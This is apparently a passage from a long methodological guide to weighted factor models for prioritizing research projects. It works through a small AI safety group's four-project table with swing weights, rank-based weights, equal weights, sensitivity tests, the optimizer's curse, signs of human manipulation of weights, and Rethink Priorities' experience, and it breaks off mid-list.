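Suppose the members compare those two swings directly. The imaginary project scores 5, 2, 3 and 5, and they can raise either its importance to 10 or its tractability to 9. They choose tractability, because a 20% chance of success seems too low, so they rate that swing at 100 and the importance swing at 80. One point of importance is then worth 80 / 5 = 16, and one point of tractability is worth 100 / 7 = 14.3. If the other two weights stay the same, importance and tractability share the remaining 0.7 in that proportion, so their weights are 0.37 and 0.33. D now beats C by 6.72 to 6.66.

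C would have stayed ahead if the members had rated the importance swing above about 82. Few people could say with confidence whether the right number was 80 or 85, so this judgement doesn't settle the choice, but the group now knows which question the choice depends on.

The same question can also show that adding is the wrong formula. Suppose a member values projects by multiplying importance by tractability. From scores of 5 and 2, raising importance to 10 adds 10 to the product and raising tractability to 9 adds 35, so this member would rate the importance swing at 29. If the member instead starts from the best scores, 10 and 9, and compares the drops, the product loses 45 when importance falls and 70 when tractability falls, so the rating becomes 64. If a member's answers from the two ends differ this much, no single pair of weights will describe what they want.

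Swing weighting also explains why project E, the study of a disused model, caused a rank reversal under min-max rescaling. E doubled the swing in importance, and so doubled its value, but the group left the importance weight at 0.4. If the group had doubled that weight before rescaling the weights to sum to 1, C would have stayed first.

The UK government recommends allowing at least half a day for all but the simplest scoring and weighting workshops. Three people could probably weight four criteria in about an hour.

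### Ranking the criteria

Members who can't agree on numerical weights may still agree on how to rank the criteria. Roszkowska argues that weights calculated from ranks are more reliable than weights people assign directly, because people are usually more confident about the order and agree on it more easily. If the criteria are scored on a fixed scale, the group should rank them by how much one extra point on each is worth.

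Several formulas turn ranks into weights. A well-known one gives rank-order centroid weights. With *n* criteria, the criterion ranked *k* gets:

weight*ₖ* = (1/*k* + 1/(*k* + 1) + … + 1/*n*) / *n*

For four criteria, the first weight is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) / 4 = 0.521, and the others are 0.271, 0.146 and 0.063. These are the averages of all sets of weights that match the ranking. If the group keeps its current ranking, C scores 7.38, A 6.63, D 6.35 and B 6.29.

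An easier way to calculate each project's total is to average four numbers: its score on the top criterion, its average on the top two, its average on the top three and its average on all four. These numbers are 10, 6, 7 and 6.5 for C, and 5, 7, 6.67 and 6.75 for D. C's large lead comes from the first number, which counts only importance. D is ahead when the group averages the top two criteria or all four, so the ranking of the criteria doesn't by itself determine which project is better.

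The evidence on this formula is mixed. *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights* compared three rank-based formulas and found that all of them were surprisingly good at identifying the best option and that centroid weights were the most accurate. *An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis* tested eight formulas against a large sample of weights that people had given in real decisions. The sum reciprocal formula came closest to those weights. Making each weight 0.716 times the one above it did just as well on three of the four measures, and the old rank sum formula was generally next best.

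Rank sum gives four criteria 4, 3, 2 and 1 points and divides each by the total, which produces the group's original weights. The 0.716 rule gives 0.385, 0.276, 0.198 and 0.141, and also ranks the projects C, D, A, B. Centroid weights are much steeper, with the top criterion getting more than half of the total weight and over eight times as much as the bottom one. A group that uses them should check that it really considers the top criterion that much more important.

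Ranking the factors takes only a few minutes but discards what people know about how much more one factor matters than another. *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error* simulated people whose judgements about weights were right on average but contained random errors. At some levels of error, asking for ratios between the weights led to better decisions than asking only for their order.

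### Equal weights and pairwise comparisons

Equal weights take no time to set. Each of the group's criteria gets 0.25, and D wins with 6.75, while A, B and C all score 6.5. But equal weights make a point of team fit count as much as a point of importance, which the group doesn't believe, so they are less neutral than they can look.

A slower alternative is to compare the criteria in pairs. The best-known version is Thomas Saaty's analytic hierarchy process. For each pair, members say which criterion matters more and how strongly, usually by choosing from set phrases. A moderate preference conventionally counts as a ratio of 3 and a strong one as 5. Software then finds the weights that best fit all the ratios.

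The extra comparisons let the group check whether each member's answers are consistent. If importance counts twice as much as tractability, and tractability three times as much as neglectedness, then importance should count six times as much as neglectedness. A member who says four has contradicted an earlier answer, and the group can ask which answer to change. Four criteria need six comparisons, which might take 20 minutes, but ten criteria need 45 comparisons. The Government Analysis Function warns that pairwise methods can take longer and make the resulting numbers harder to explain.

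The main criticism of the analytic hierarchy process is that it can produce rank reversals. Its original form rescales the options' scores so that each column sums to 1, which causes the same problem as min-max rescaling. A group can avoid this by using the comparisons only for weights and keeping its anchored scale for scores. It should also compare swings or single points, because comparing criteria by name alone brings back the problem with dividing 100 points.

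### Inferring weights from past choices

A group can also work out the weights it already uses. Members score a set of past or imaginary projects on each criterion and separately give each project an overall rating. A regression then estimates how much each criterion influenced the overall ratings by finding the weights that best reproduce them from the criterion scores. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) traces the idea to a 1923 article by Henry Wallace on how people judged corn.

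This method needs a lot of data. Dawes says that when a regression predicts outcomes, it needs 15 or 20 cases per criterion before its weights do better than equal ones. For four criteria that would be 60 to 80 projects, far more than a group of three has chosen between. They could rate imaginary projects instead, at about a minute each, but people may judge a three-line description differently from work they would have to do. The method also reproduces the group's habits. If the group has always favored quick projects, the regression will put a large weight on tractability whether or not that was wise.

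The table shows the group's totals under the weights worked out so far.

| Method | Weights (importance, tractability, neglectedness, team fit) | C | D | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 6.90 | 6.60 | 6.50 | 6.30 |
| One swing judgement | 0.37, 0.33, 0.20, 0.10 | 6.66 | 6.72 | 6.50 | 6.36 |
| Equal | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 6.50 | 6.75 | 6.50 | 6.50 |
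| Rank-order centroid | 0.521, 0.271, 0.146, 0.063 | 7.38 | 6.35 | 6.63 | 6.29 |

C and D each win twice, so the choice of method matters here. Research on prediction might suggest that it shouldn't.

### The case against careful weights

Dawes calls a linear model "improper" if its weights come from something other than the best statistical fit, such as intuition, a regression on an expert's judgements, or a random number generator. He reports five comparisons between such models and human judges.

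In the first, 29 clinical psychologists used 11 personality test scores to judge whether each of 861 psychiatric patients was neurotic or psychotic. In the next two, psychology students at Illinois and Oregon predicted the first-year grades of 90 graduate students from ten measures. The fourth compared an admissions committee's ratings of students with the faculty's ratings of the same students a few years later. In the fifth, an artificial task, people estimated the value of ellipses from their size, shape and grayness.

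For each comparison, Dawes and his colleague Corrigan generated 10,000 sets of random weights. They fixed only the direction of each weight, so that better test scores, for example, always counted in a student's favor. The table shows the correlation between each set of predictions and the actual outcome, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relationship. The last column shows the results for a regression tested on cases it wasn't fitted to.

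| Prediction | Judges | Model of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Value of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

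Equal weights beat the judges, the models of the judges and the average random weights every time. They also beat the regression in three of the four comparisons that included one. The exception was the psychiatric study, which had the most cases per measure. Dawes concluded that the choice of variables matters much more than the weights, because many different sets of weights give nearly the same predictions. (The title of an earlier version of the argument, Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, was less polite about the judges.)

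Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, tested random weights on 847 candidates for management jobs. Psychologists had rated each candidate on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, and had then given an overall rating. Yu and Kuncel checked how well different ways of combining the seven ratings predicted supervisors' later ratings of job performance. They drew 10,000 sets of each of two kinds of random weights. One kind was the same for every candidate, and the other was redrawn for each candidate.

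| Way of combining the ratings | Company A | Company B, first sample | Company B, second sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists' overall rating | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Equal weights | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Best-fitting weights | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Random weights, same for everyone (average) | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Random weights, new for each candidate (average) | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

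Random weights that stayed the same for every candidate beat the psychologists in 77% of the draws at Company A and in every draw at Company B. Random weights that changed from one candidate to the next did about half as well. At Company B, these changing weights were on average about as good as the psychologists.

The best-fitting weights have an unfair advantage in this table, because Yu and Kuncel fitted them to the same candidates used to test them. Even so, they beat equal weights by enough to suggest that good weights help if a group can find them. When good weights aren't known, Yu and Kuncel advise adding up the scores without weighting them.

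A group member who talks mostly about importance when defending project C and mostly about tractability when defending project D is changing the weights between projects. Applying almost any fixed set of sensible weights to every project would be better.

### When equal weights fail

Equal weights did well in these studies partly because the measures mostly agreed with one another. Dawes notes that different weights give similar results as long as the criteria aren't negatively correlated. With two criteria, this is easy to show. Suppose one person counts *X* double and another counts *Y* double, and both criteria have the same spread. If *r* is the correlation between *X* and *Y*, the correlation between the two people's totals is:

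(4 + 5*r*) / (5 + 4*r*)

When *r* is 0.5, the totals have a correlation of 0.93, so the disagreement about weights hardly matters. When *r* is 0, which is Dawes's example, the correlation is 0.80. It falls to 0.50 when *r* is −0.5, and to about −0.91 when *r* is −0.99, so the two people would then rank the options in nearly opposite orders.

The correlation between importance and tractability in the group's table is −0.99. The projects rank C, A, B, D on importance and D, B, A, C on tractability. Shortlisting tends to produce this pattern. If a group judged projects only on those two criteria and removed every project that another one dominated, the rest would always be in opposite orders on the two criteria, apart from exact ties. With more criteria, the orders don't have to be opposite, but a shortlist still tends to consist of projects that made up for a weakness somewhere. Dawes mentions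 a similar problem in studies of graduate students, which can include only those who were admitted. A student admitted with poor grades was probably very strong in some other way.

Equal weights can also give a lopsided project the same score as a balanced one. C's scores of 10, 2, 9 and 5 average 6.5, and so do A's scores of 7, 7, 4 and 8. If the best safety projects are often lopsided, perhaps because people have already taken the ones that are both important and easy, equal weights will tend to rank them in the middle.

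Even equal weights can produce different rankings, depending on whether the scores are standardized first. Dawes applied equal weights to standardized scores, because adding a test score in the hundreds to a grade average below 4 would make no sense. With equal weights, D comes first on the group's original scale. If the group converts its columns to z-scores before adding them, B comes first with 0.11, followed by A with 0.04, C with −0.06 and D with −0.09.

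In these studies, researchers could use a later outcome, such as grades, to find which weights worked best. Some of the group's weights are similar predictions, such as how much team fit improves the chance of success. Others express what the group values, such as how much training a new member matters compared with reducing risk. A regression couldn't find the correct weights for these, even with thousands of projects, because no outcome data can determine what the group should value.

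Equal weights can still be useful when people disagree about what they want. In 1974, the Denver police wanted to switch to a bullet that was better at stopping attackers, and civil liberties groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. Dawes describes how two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, had ballistics experts rate bullets on stopping power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers weighted the three ratings equally. They found a bullet with more stopping power and less risk of injury than the one in use, and the city adopted it.

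The old bullet was a poor compromise, so a new one could improve on it in every respect. Only eight bullets remained after removing any that were worse than another on both stopping power and harm, and any sensible weights would have picked one of those eight. Choosing among the eight was harder, and the group's choice among its last four projects is more like that second choice. For a long list with many poor ideas, equal weights are probably good enough, provided someone checks the rejected projects for lopsided ones like C.

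### Stated weights and actual influence

Correlations between criteria, like differences in the spread of their scores, can give a criterion more or less influence than its weight suggests. Paruolo and colleagues give the example of a university dean who wants to count publications, teaching and administrative work equally. The dean standardizes the three scores to give them the same spread, then adds them up. But if teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and neither is correlated with publications, each of them explains 66% of the variation in the total, while publications explain only 23%. (The percentages overlap, so they don't have to sum to 100.) A researcher could fairly complain that teaching counts almost three times as much as publications.

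Paruolo and colleagues measure a criterion's influence by how much the variation in the totals would shrink, on average, if that criterion were held fixed. If the relationship is a straight line, this is the square of the correlation between the criterion and the total. They applied the measure to six published indices and found that stated weights rarely matched actual influence:

- In the 2009 Human Development Index, the weights ranged from 11% for school enrollment to 33% for income and life expectancy, but all four measures had about the same influence. They were so strongly correlated that the weights were, in the researchers' words, "little more than cosmetic".
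- In the 2008 *Times Higher Education Supplement* university ranking, the ratio of teachers to students had a weight of 20% but only about 9% of the total influence.
- The Sustainable Society Index gave equal weights to the sustainable use of resources and to a category called "sustainable world". Holding the first fixed would have removed about two-thirds of the variation between countries, and holding the second fixed would have removed less than a tenth. Negative correlations between the categories caused most of this gap.

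For most of the indices, the researchers found that no set of positive weights could have given each measure its intended influence.

The group can run a simple version of this check by calculating how closely each column follows the original totals.

| Criterion | Weight | Correlation with the total |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | 0.4 | 0.74 |
| Tractability | 0.3 | −0.79 |
| Neglectedness | 0.2 | 0.98 |
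| Team fit | 0.1 | −1.00 |

The final ranking, C, D, A, B, matches the ranking by neglectedness, which has only half the weight of importance, and reverses the ranking by team fit. Importance and tractability nearly cancel out across the whole table, as they do between C and D. With only four projects, these correlations describe this table, not projects in general. Keeping the minus signs matters because if the group squared the correlations, team fit would seem to be the most influential criterion, even though the model ranks the projects with the best fit lowest.

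In a table for choosing projects, a weight is a rate of exchange between factors, and correct rates can easily produce uneven influence. For example, safety should have little influence on the choice between equally safe cars. The group therefore doesn't necessarily need to adjust its weights until importance has 40% of the influence. Paruolo and colleagues studied indices whose publishers present the weights as statements of importance, so a mismatch between weight and influence can mislead readers. For a project table, the check is more useful for explaining the result than for setting the weights.

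### Fixing the weights before scoring

The swing judgement moved only 0.03 of weight from importance to tractability, which was enough to put D ahead of C. A member who wanted D to win could find a defensible argument for a change that small. Groups usually guard against this by fixing the weights before anyone knows the scores.

Charity Entrepreneurship set the questions, scoring descriptions and weights for its 2019/2020 research process in advance. It compares this to preregistration, where scientists publish their analysis plan before they see the data. The organization expected the approach to help researchers with different starting intuitions reach the same conclusions, and to produce results that would surprise them. It also recognized that a fixed weight can overemphasize a factor that usually matters but is nearly irrelevant to a particular idea.

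Swing weighting uses the highest and lowest scores in the table, which seems to conflict with fixing weights early. The Government Analysis Function describes how to avoid this by defining each criterion's range without reference to the options. Buyers who publish their criteria before suppliers bid have to do something like this. The group could ask how much it would value going from a 20% to an 80% chance of the planned result, compared with going from one described level of importance to another. Dividing each answer by the number of points that change spans on the scoring scale gives weights that don't depend on which projects are on the list. If the group prefers to use the actual ranges, one person can read out the highest and lowest score in each column without saying which projects they belong to.

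The argument against fixed weights is that people don't fully know what they want until they see what their weights imply. A surprising winner can expose a mistake, and under the UK government's guide, facilitators check that the final order roughly matches what the group expected from its scores. If the members see C in first place and realize that none of them would spend six months on a 20% chance, they have learned something about their preferences that they didn't learn by dividing 100 points.

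A result that feels wrong may still be right. Dawes recalls a hospital that stopped using a formula for telling neurosis from psychosis because the formula made obvious errors, although no clinician was known to have done better. A group that changes its weights whenever the winner looks odd will end up with the project it would have picked without a table.

A reasonable compromise is to allow changes but require a reason that doesn't mention any particular project. "We would want more than three points of importance in return for a 40-point lower chance of success" is such a reason, and it applies to every row. "C feels too risky" is too vague. It might mean that the weight on tractability is too low, that C's score of 2 is too generous, or that the group wants a floor, and each needs a different correction. After any change, the group should recalculate all totals and keep the old weights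 beside the new ones, so that a colleague whose project lost can see what changed and why.

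## Testing whether the ranking holds

Several small changes have already erased C's 0.3-point lead over D. In a sensitivity analysis, the group deliberately changes the weights, scores or criteria to see whether the ranking changes. It makes sense to run the quick tests first. The first three below take a few minutes each in a spreadsheet, and the simulation takes perhaps an hour.

### Find the weight at which two projects swap

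Suppose a member doubts the weight of 0.4 on importance. Call that weight *w*, and let tractability, neglectedness and team fit share the rest in their current ratio of 3:2:1. The totals for C and D are then:

C = 10*w* + (1 − *w*) × (3 × 2 + 2 × 9 + 1 × 5) / 6 = 10*w* + (29/6)(1 − *w*)

D = 5*w* + (1 − *w*) × (3 × 9 + 2 × 6 + 1 × 7) / 6 = 5*w* + (46/6)(1 − *w*)

Setting the two equal gives the crossing point:

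5*w* = (17/6)(1 − *w*)

30*w* = 17 − 17*w*

*w* = 17/47 ≈ 0.36

C leads D only while importance has a weight above about 0.36, and the group used 0.40.

A shortcut is to divide C's overall lead, 0.3, by its five-point lead on importance. The result, 0.06, is the cut in the importance weight that produces a tie. This lowers the weight from 0.40 to 0.34. The weights then sum to 0.94, so rescaling them to sum to 1 makes the importance weight 0.34 / 0.94 = 0.36. *A Framework for Evaluating the Siting of Fusion Power* (2026) applies a similar formula to all 3,570 pairs among 85 retired coal sites. If the required cut is larger than the weight, no reduction in that weight can reverse the pair's order.

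The same calculation for each criterion, against all three rivals, shows where C is vulnerable:

| Criterion | Current weight | C loses first place when the weight is | New leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | 0.40 | below 0.36 | D |
| Tractability | 0.30 | above 0.33 | D |
| Neglectedness | 0.20 | below 0.13 | A |
| Team fit | 0.10 | above 0.21 | A |

Doubling the weight on team fit does not change the winner, but changing either of the two largest weights by about a tenth puts D first.

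Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2009) measure how firmly one option leads another in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*. They divide the lead by the sum of the lead and the trailing option's biggest advantage on any criterion. For C over D, that is 0.3 / (0.3 + 7) = 0.04, so the two projects would tie if the group took 4% off every weight and added the total to tractability. The average for pairs among the top ten countries in the 2004 Human Development Index was 0.35, even though their scores were very close.

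### Change one score

Scores can be wrong as well as weights, and *A sensitivity analysis approach for some deterministic multi-criteria decision-making methods* (1997) presents a method for testing both. In the group's table, lowering C's importance score from 10 to 9 reduces its total by 0.4 points to 6.5, which puts it behind D and level with A.

The lead between two projects divided by a criterion's weight is how far a score on that criterion can move before they tie. C would tie with D if C's score fell by 0.75 points on importance, 1 on tractability, 1.5 on neglectedness or 3 on team fit. They would also tie if D's score rose by the same amount on any one of these criteria, provided the scale goes that high.

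The group needs to compare these margins with the uncertainty in each score. C's tractability looks like the least certain score in the table, but even if it could be anywhere from 1 to 4, for example, C would at worst tie with D. C's importance score is a bigger concern. It is already 10, the top of the scale, so it can only be too high, and if it is too high by one point, C loses first place.

Small errors can also combine, and scores based on impressions can't be assumed accurate to within half a point. If C's importance and D's tractability are both really 9.5, D wins by 6.75 to 6.70.

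### Drop each criterion

Next, the group deletes one column at a time and rescales the remaining weights so that they sum to 1.

| Criterion dropped | A | B | C | D | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.50 | 6.30 | 6.90 | 6.60 | C |
| Importance | 6.17 | 6.50 | 4.83 | 7.67 | D |
| Tractability | 6.29 | 5.57 | 9.00 | 5.57 | C |
| Neglectedness | 7.13 | 7.13 | 6.38 | 6.75 | A and B |
| Team fit | 6.33 | 6.00 | 7.11 | 6.56 | C |

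Some of these rows matter more than others. Nobody would seriously propose ignoring importance when choosing safety research, so C's sharp drop in that row isn't a reason to doubt its ranking. Leaving out neglectedness is easier to defend, since a member might think that the group can't judge it or that AI agents will soon change it for every project. Without that column, C drops from first to last, and the two projects that were at the bottom tie for first.

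Dropping team fit doesn't change the order. If the group were scoring 20 more projects, it could probably save some time by scoring team fit only for the finalists.

### Draw the weights and scores at random

The tests so far change one thing at a time. Butler, Jia and Dyer (1997), in *Simulation Techniques for the Sensitivity Analysis of Multicriteria Decision-Models*, proposed changing all the weights at once, at random, and looking at the results statistically. A group can do the same with its scores:

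1. Draw a random set of weights that sum to 1.
2. Draw each score at random from the range the members gave it.
3. Calculate the totals and rank the projects.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times.
5. Count how often each project comes first, and how often it comes last.

In a spreadsheet, −LN(RAND()) gives a random number for each criterion, and dividing each number by their sum gives the weights. Every possible set of weights is then equally likely, whereas dividing plain random numbers by their sum would produce too many sets that are close to equal. The weights follow the simplest case of the Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of drawing random shares. *How Stable Is a PNT Resilience Score?* (2026) uses a Dirichlet distribution to test ratings of navigation and timing systems, and reports how often the winner differs from the usual one.

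Butler and colleagues considered three cases: knowing nothing about the weights, knowing only the order of the criteria, and knowing more, such as rough limits on the weights. In the second case, the group sorts each random set of weights and gives the largest to importance, the next to tractability, and so on.

The choice between these cases can decide the result. For one pair of projects with fixed scores, the group can calculate the answer exactly, without a simulation. C beats D whenever

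5*w*₁ − 7*w*₂ + 3*w*₃ − 2*w*₄ > 0,

where the four weights are in the same order as the columns. This holds for 47% of all possible sets of weights, which makes the pair look like a coin toss. Among sets that keep the group's order of criteria, it holds for 84%. Agreeing that importance comes first and tractability second therefore helps C a great deal, even if the members can't agree on a single number.

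Narrow limits can make a ranking look more stable than it is. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) drew 10,000 sets of weights, but let each weight move by only five percentage points. No two of the five industries tested swapped places in more than 5% of the draws, and the paper concludes that the data determine the ranking. That conclusion holds within those limits, but the test gives little evidence of what would happen if someone disagreed with the weights by more than five points. For C and D, a five-point shift is enough to change the winner.

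The ranges for scores need the same care. *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025), a study of aviation safety, varies each factor by a fixed percentage, such as 10% either way. In the group's table, that would let the tractability score move by only 0.2 points for C, the open theoretical problem, but by 0.9 for D, the replication, as if the group knew far more about C than about D. The ranges that members wrote down when they scored are a better choice.

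If C came first in 60% of the runs, that would mean it won under 60% of the assumptions the group chose to draw from, not that it had a 60% chance of being the best project. The simulation also can't reveal errors that all three members share.

To find out whether the choice depends more on the weights or the scores, the group can also repeat the simulation with fixed scores and random weights, then with fixed weights and random scores, and see which set of runs changes the winner more often. *Maritime Connectivity Vulnerability Index* (2026) did a more formal version of this test on a ranking of 185 economies and attributed 83% of the uncertainty in ranks to the weights and 16% to noise in the data. Noise could easily account for a larger share in a ranking of research projects, because shipping data are presumably much better than three people's impressions of a theory project.

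### What to conclude from the tests

If one project leads in nearly every test, the group can stop analyzing and start work. More precise weights wouldn't change what it does.

Often a few projects keep trading places at the top while the rest stay behind, and the group should then treat the leaders as tied. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which rates countries' preparedness for the possibility of sentient AI, puts them in tiers and warns that small differences within a tier may be scoring noise. A project group can also use tiers and choose within the top one on other grounds, such as which project is easiest to abandon after two weeks.

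Sometimes the tests show that the ranking depends on one judgement, which should then get the next day of research. AIM's template in *Thinking About Decisions as a Weighted Factor Model* has a space for these key factors below the comparison of the top options. As a personal guess, the post still gives the option chosen this way only about a 66% chance of being the best in hindsight, compared with 20% for a more typical decision process.

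For the group of three, C and D belong in the same tier, and A is close enough that the group shouldn't dismiss it. C's 10 for importance is the most useful score to investigate. Someone could spend a day writing down what the group might prove in six months and asking two researchers outside the group what they would do differently if it were true. If they say "not much", C's importance score should fall by at least a point and D should rank first. C's 9 for neglectedness is the next score to check, since a two-point drop would also put D ahead and an afternoon's search might be enough to settle it.

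### How often published rankings change

Statisticians have run tests like these on many composite indices, which rank countries or institutions by weighted scores. The robustness of those rankings ranges from reassuring to quite poor.

The Global Innovation Index is one of the rankings that held up better when tested. *Joint Research Centre (JRC) statistical audit of the 2025 Global Innovation Index* (Lagüera González, Ravanos and colleagues, 2025) ran 5,000 simulations that varied the weights, the formula and the treatment of missing data. Of 139 economies, 73% had a published rank fewer than three places from their median rank in the simulations. But for seven economies, the range covering 90% of the simulations was more than 20 places wide. Brunei, officially 88th, had a range of 33 places. The auditors advise readers not to take those seven ranks at face value.

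The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) was less stable. Among versions of the index that added up scores, only about a third of countries moved five places or fewer, and about two-thirds moved ten or fewer. Its ranks were steadiest at the top and bottom. Most of the uncertainty in the maritime index was also in the middle of the ranking, where scores were similar.

Foster and colleagues applied a stricter test by counting how many comparisons between two countries hold under every possible set of weights. A comparison holds only if one country dominates the other. For the 2004 Human Development Index, 69.8% of all comparisons among 177 countries held, but only 4 of the 45 among the top ten did. When the weights could move at most a quarter of the way from their original values toward each extreme, those shares rose to 91.8% overall and 46.7% in the top ten.

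A shortlist of research projects is more like the top ten than the full list. None of the six pairs in the group's table would pass the strict test.

A ranking based on 12 criteria is also likely to depend more on its weights than one based on four, because each added criterion gives a weaker project another chance to outscore a stronger one. Foster and colleagues tested an environmental index by combining the same data into two, six or ten criteria. With two criteria, 47.4% of comparisons had the same result under every weighting, but only 4.2% did with six and 1.5% with ten.

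Rankings can also change when the list of options changes, as in the rank reversal caused by adding a worthless project. *Closing a 17-Year Gap* (Cabral, Giarda and colleagues, 2025) reproduced 27 published examples from 20 decision methods. Making the other options worse left the top option in first place in 96.3% of the examples, but in 48.1%, a ranking rebuilt by comparing two options at a time differed from the original.

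### Why the winner's score is probably too high

Even if a project stays first in every test, its total is probably too high. Projects reach the top of a list partly because they are good and partly because the people scoring them happened to err in their favor. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that this happens even when no individual estimate is biased, because choosing the highest estimate introduces a bias.

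Smith and Winkler's simplest case has three options and estimates with a typical error of one unit (one standard deviation). In a 2007 correction to the paper, they recalculated how far the chosen option's estimate would exceed its true value on average. The table shows some of the results. The gap is the distance between the true values of neighboring options.

| Gap between true values | Chance of choosing the best | Average overestimate |
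|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 0.6 | 59% | 0.71 |
| 1.0 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2.0 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3.0 | 98% | 0.07 |

The second row is close to the group's situation. With the 1.5-point scoring errors assumed earlier, the average of three members' totals is typically off by about 0.47. If three projects' true totals are spaced 0.3 points apart, each gap is about 0.6 times that error. The group would choose the best project about 59% of the time, and the winner's total would be about a third of a point too high on average, slightly more than C's lead.

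Longer lists make the problem worse. With 30 equally good projects, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by about two standard errors on average, compared with 0.85 with three.

A simple correction is to move each total toward the average of the list:

expected value = average + reliability × (total − average)

Reliability is the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences. Suppose the group scores 20 rough ideas, the average total is 5, and the top idea gets 8. Three raters might reach a reliability of 0.5. The top idea's expected value would then be 5 + 0.5 × 3 = 6.5, so half of its 3-point lead over the average is probably luck.

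If all the totals are equally reliable, this correction doesn't change the order. In a blog post also called *The optimizer's curse*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) points out that the person choosing expects too much from their decisions, though the decisions themselves aren't bad. The group should still pick the top project, but it shouldn't promise a funder that the project will turn out to be worth an 8.

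The order can change when some totals are less reliable than others. Suppose the long list averaged 5.5, and the group thinks its total for C has a reliability of 0.4 and its total for D 0.8, because replications are easier to judge than open theoretical problems. The corrected totals are 5.5 + 0.4 × 1.4 = 6.06 for C and 5.5 + 0.8 × 1.1 = 6.38 for D, which puts D ahead. But the group has no record from which to estimate these reliabilities, so a member who prefers D could choose values that favor it, just as they could with weights.

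A less technical remedy is to have someone who hasn't seen the original scores score the finalists again, and to use only the new scores to estimate how good the finalists are. This avoids the inflation in the original scores because the new ones played no part in selecting the finalists. Choosing the project with the highest new score brings back some of the bias, but less than before, because there are fewer projects to choose from.

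Selection on noise also matters when a group considers replacing its current project. A new idea picked from a list of 20 for its high score is probably overrated, whereas the group knows its current project well and didn't just pick it that way. The new idea should therefore have to beat the current project by a clear margin, or the group will keep abandoning work for ideas that looked better than they were.

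### Signs that someone adjusted the model to get an answer

The same fragility makes the table easy to manipulate. Each of the group's four projects wins under a set of weights that somebody could defend:

| Weights (importance, tractability, neglectedness, team fit) | Possible argument | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | Importance matters most | 6.5 | 6.3 | 6.9 | 6.6 |
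| 0.35, 0.35, 0.20, 0.10 | An important project is no use if it fails | 6.5 | 6.4 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| 0.45, 0.35, 0.10, 0.10 | Neglectedness is too hard to judge | 6.8 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 0.30, 0.30, 0.10, 0.30 | The team should do what it is best at | 7.0 | 7.2 | 6.0 | 6.9 |

*The Sentience Readiness Index* cites a warning by the statistician Andrea Saltelli that indices without rigorous sensitivity analysis can be "constructed to tell any story". A member who wanted a particular project could skew the ranking without being dishonest, by looking for mistakes while another project was winning and stopping once the preferred one came out on top.

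The clearest sign that someone has adjusted the weights to favour a project is a late change that moves a weight just past a crossing point. An importance weight of 0.37 may come from an honest swing judgement, but if it was 0.35 until somebody saw the totals, the rest of the group should ask why it changed. Late changes that all help the same project are also suspicious. If five independent corrections were each as likely to hurt a project as to help it, all five would help it only about 3% of the time.

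Changes to the rows and columns deserve the same attention. Someone may add a criterion after the first totals are calculated, and the favorite may score highest on it. Splitting a column where the favorite does well can also help it. If the table rescales its scores, adding a project that has no chance of winning can help the favorite too.

A sensitivity analysis can mislead readers if it reports only a range of weights in which the winner stays the same. A member could truthfully report that C stayed ahead of D at every importance weight from 0.37 to 0.43 without mentioning the result at 0.35. Readers should look for the weight at which the winner changes.

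Most of this is easy to check with saved copies of the table. The group can also let each project's proposer choose the weights that suit it best, within limits agreed beforehand. Lagüera González and colleagues use a version of this in their audit, a "benefit of the doubt" model that gives each economy the weights that maximize its score. If a project still loses under its own best weights, its proposer can't blame the weights. The table hasn't settled the choice if several projects win this way.

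## What happened when organizations used these models

Rethink Priorities used weighted factor models to look for projects that would reduce existential risk, and Charity Entrepreneurship used them to choose which charities to start. Both have described their methods in detail and came to rely on the models less.

### Rethink Priorities' two rounds

In early 2022, Rethink Priorities set up the group that later became its Existential Security Team. The team reported to Peter Wildeford, whose 2016 post described the spreadsheet method. It spent much of its first year looking for "megaprojects", which could absorb very large amounts of money and staff. According to a strategy document (Rethink Priorities, 2023), the team scored each idea on how much existential risk it would reduce, its cost, its tractability, its downside risk, and Rethink Priorities' comparative advantage in working on it.

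The team then grouped the ideas by their average rank and how much the scorers' ranks varied. This distinguishes ideas that have the same average. Suppose the three members of the small research group rank their four projects separately. The first ranks them C, D, A, B, the second C, D, B, A, and the third A, D, B, C. Projects C and D both have an average rank of 2, but everyone ranked D second, while two members ranked C first and one ranked it last. D is a safe candidate for the shortlist, but the group should discuss C because its members disagree about it.

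Most of the team's favorite ideas turned out not to need a huge budget. The team also dropped roughly 40% of the ideas that it researched for another 5 to 10 hours. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, there was much less money for this kind of work, and the team turned to helping founders start smaller projects.

The second round, in 2023, started with about 300 ideas, of which about 80% came from people outside the team. Rethink Priorities outlines the process in the appendix to its published list:

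1. Three researchers scored the ideas in a weighted factor model, spending about two minutes on each.
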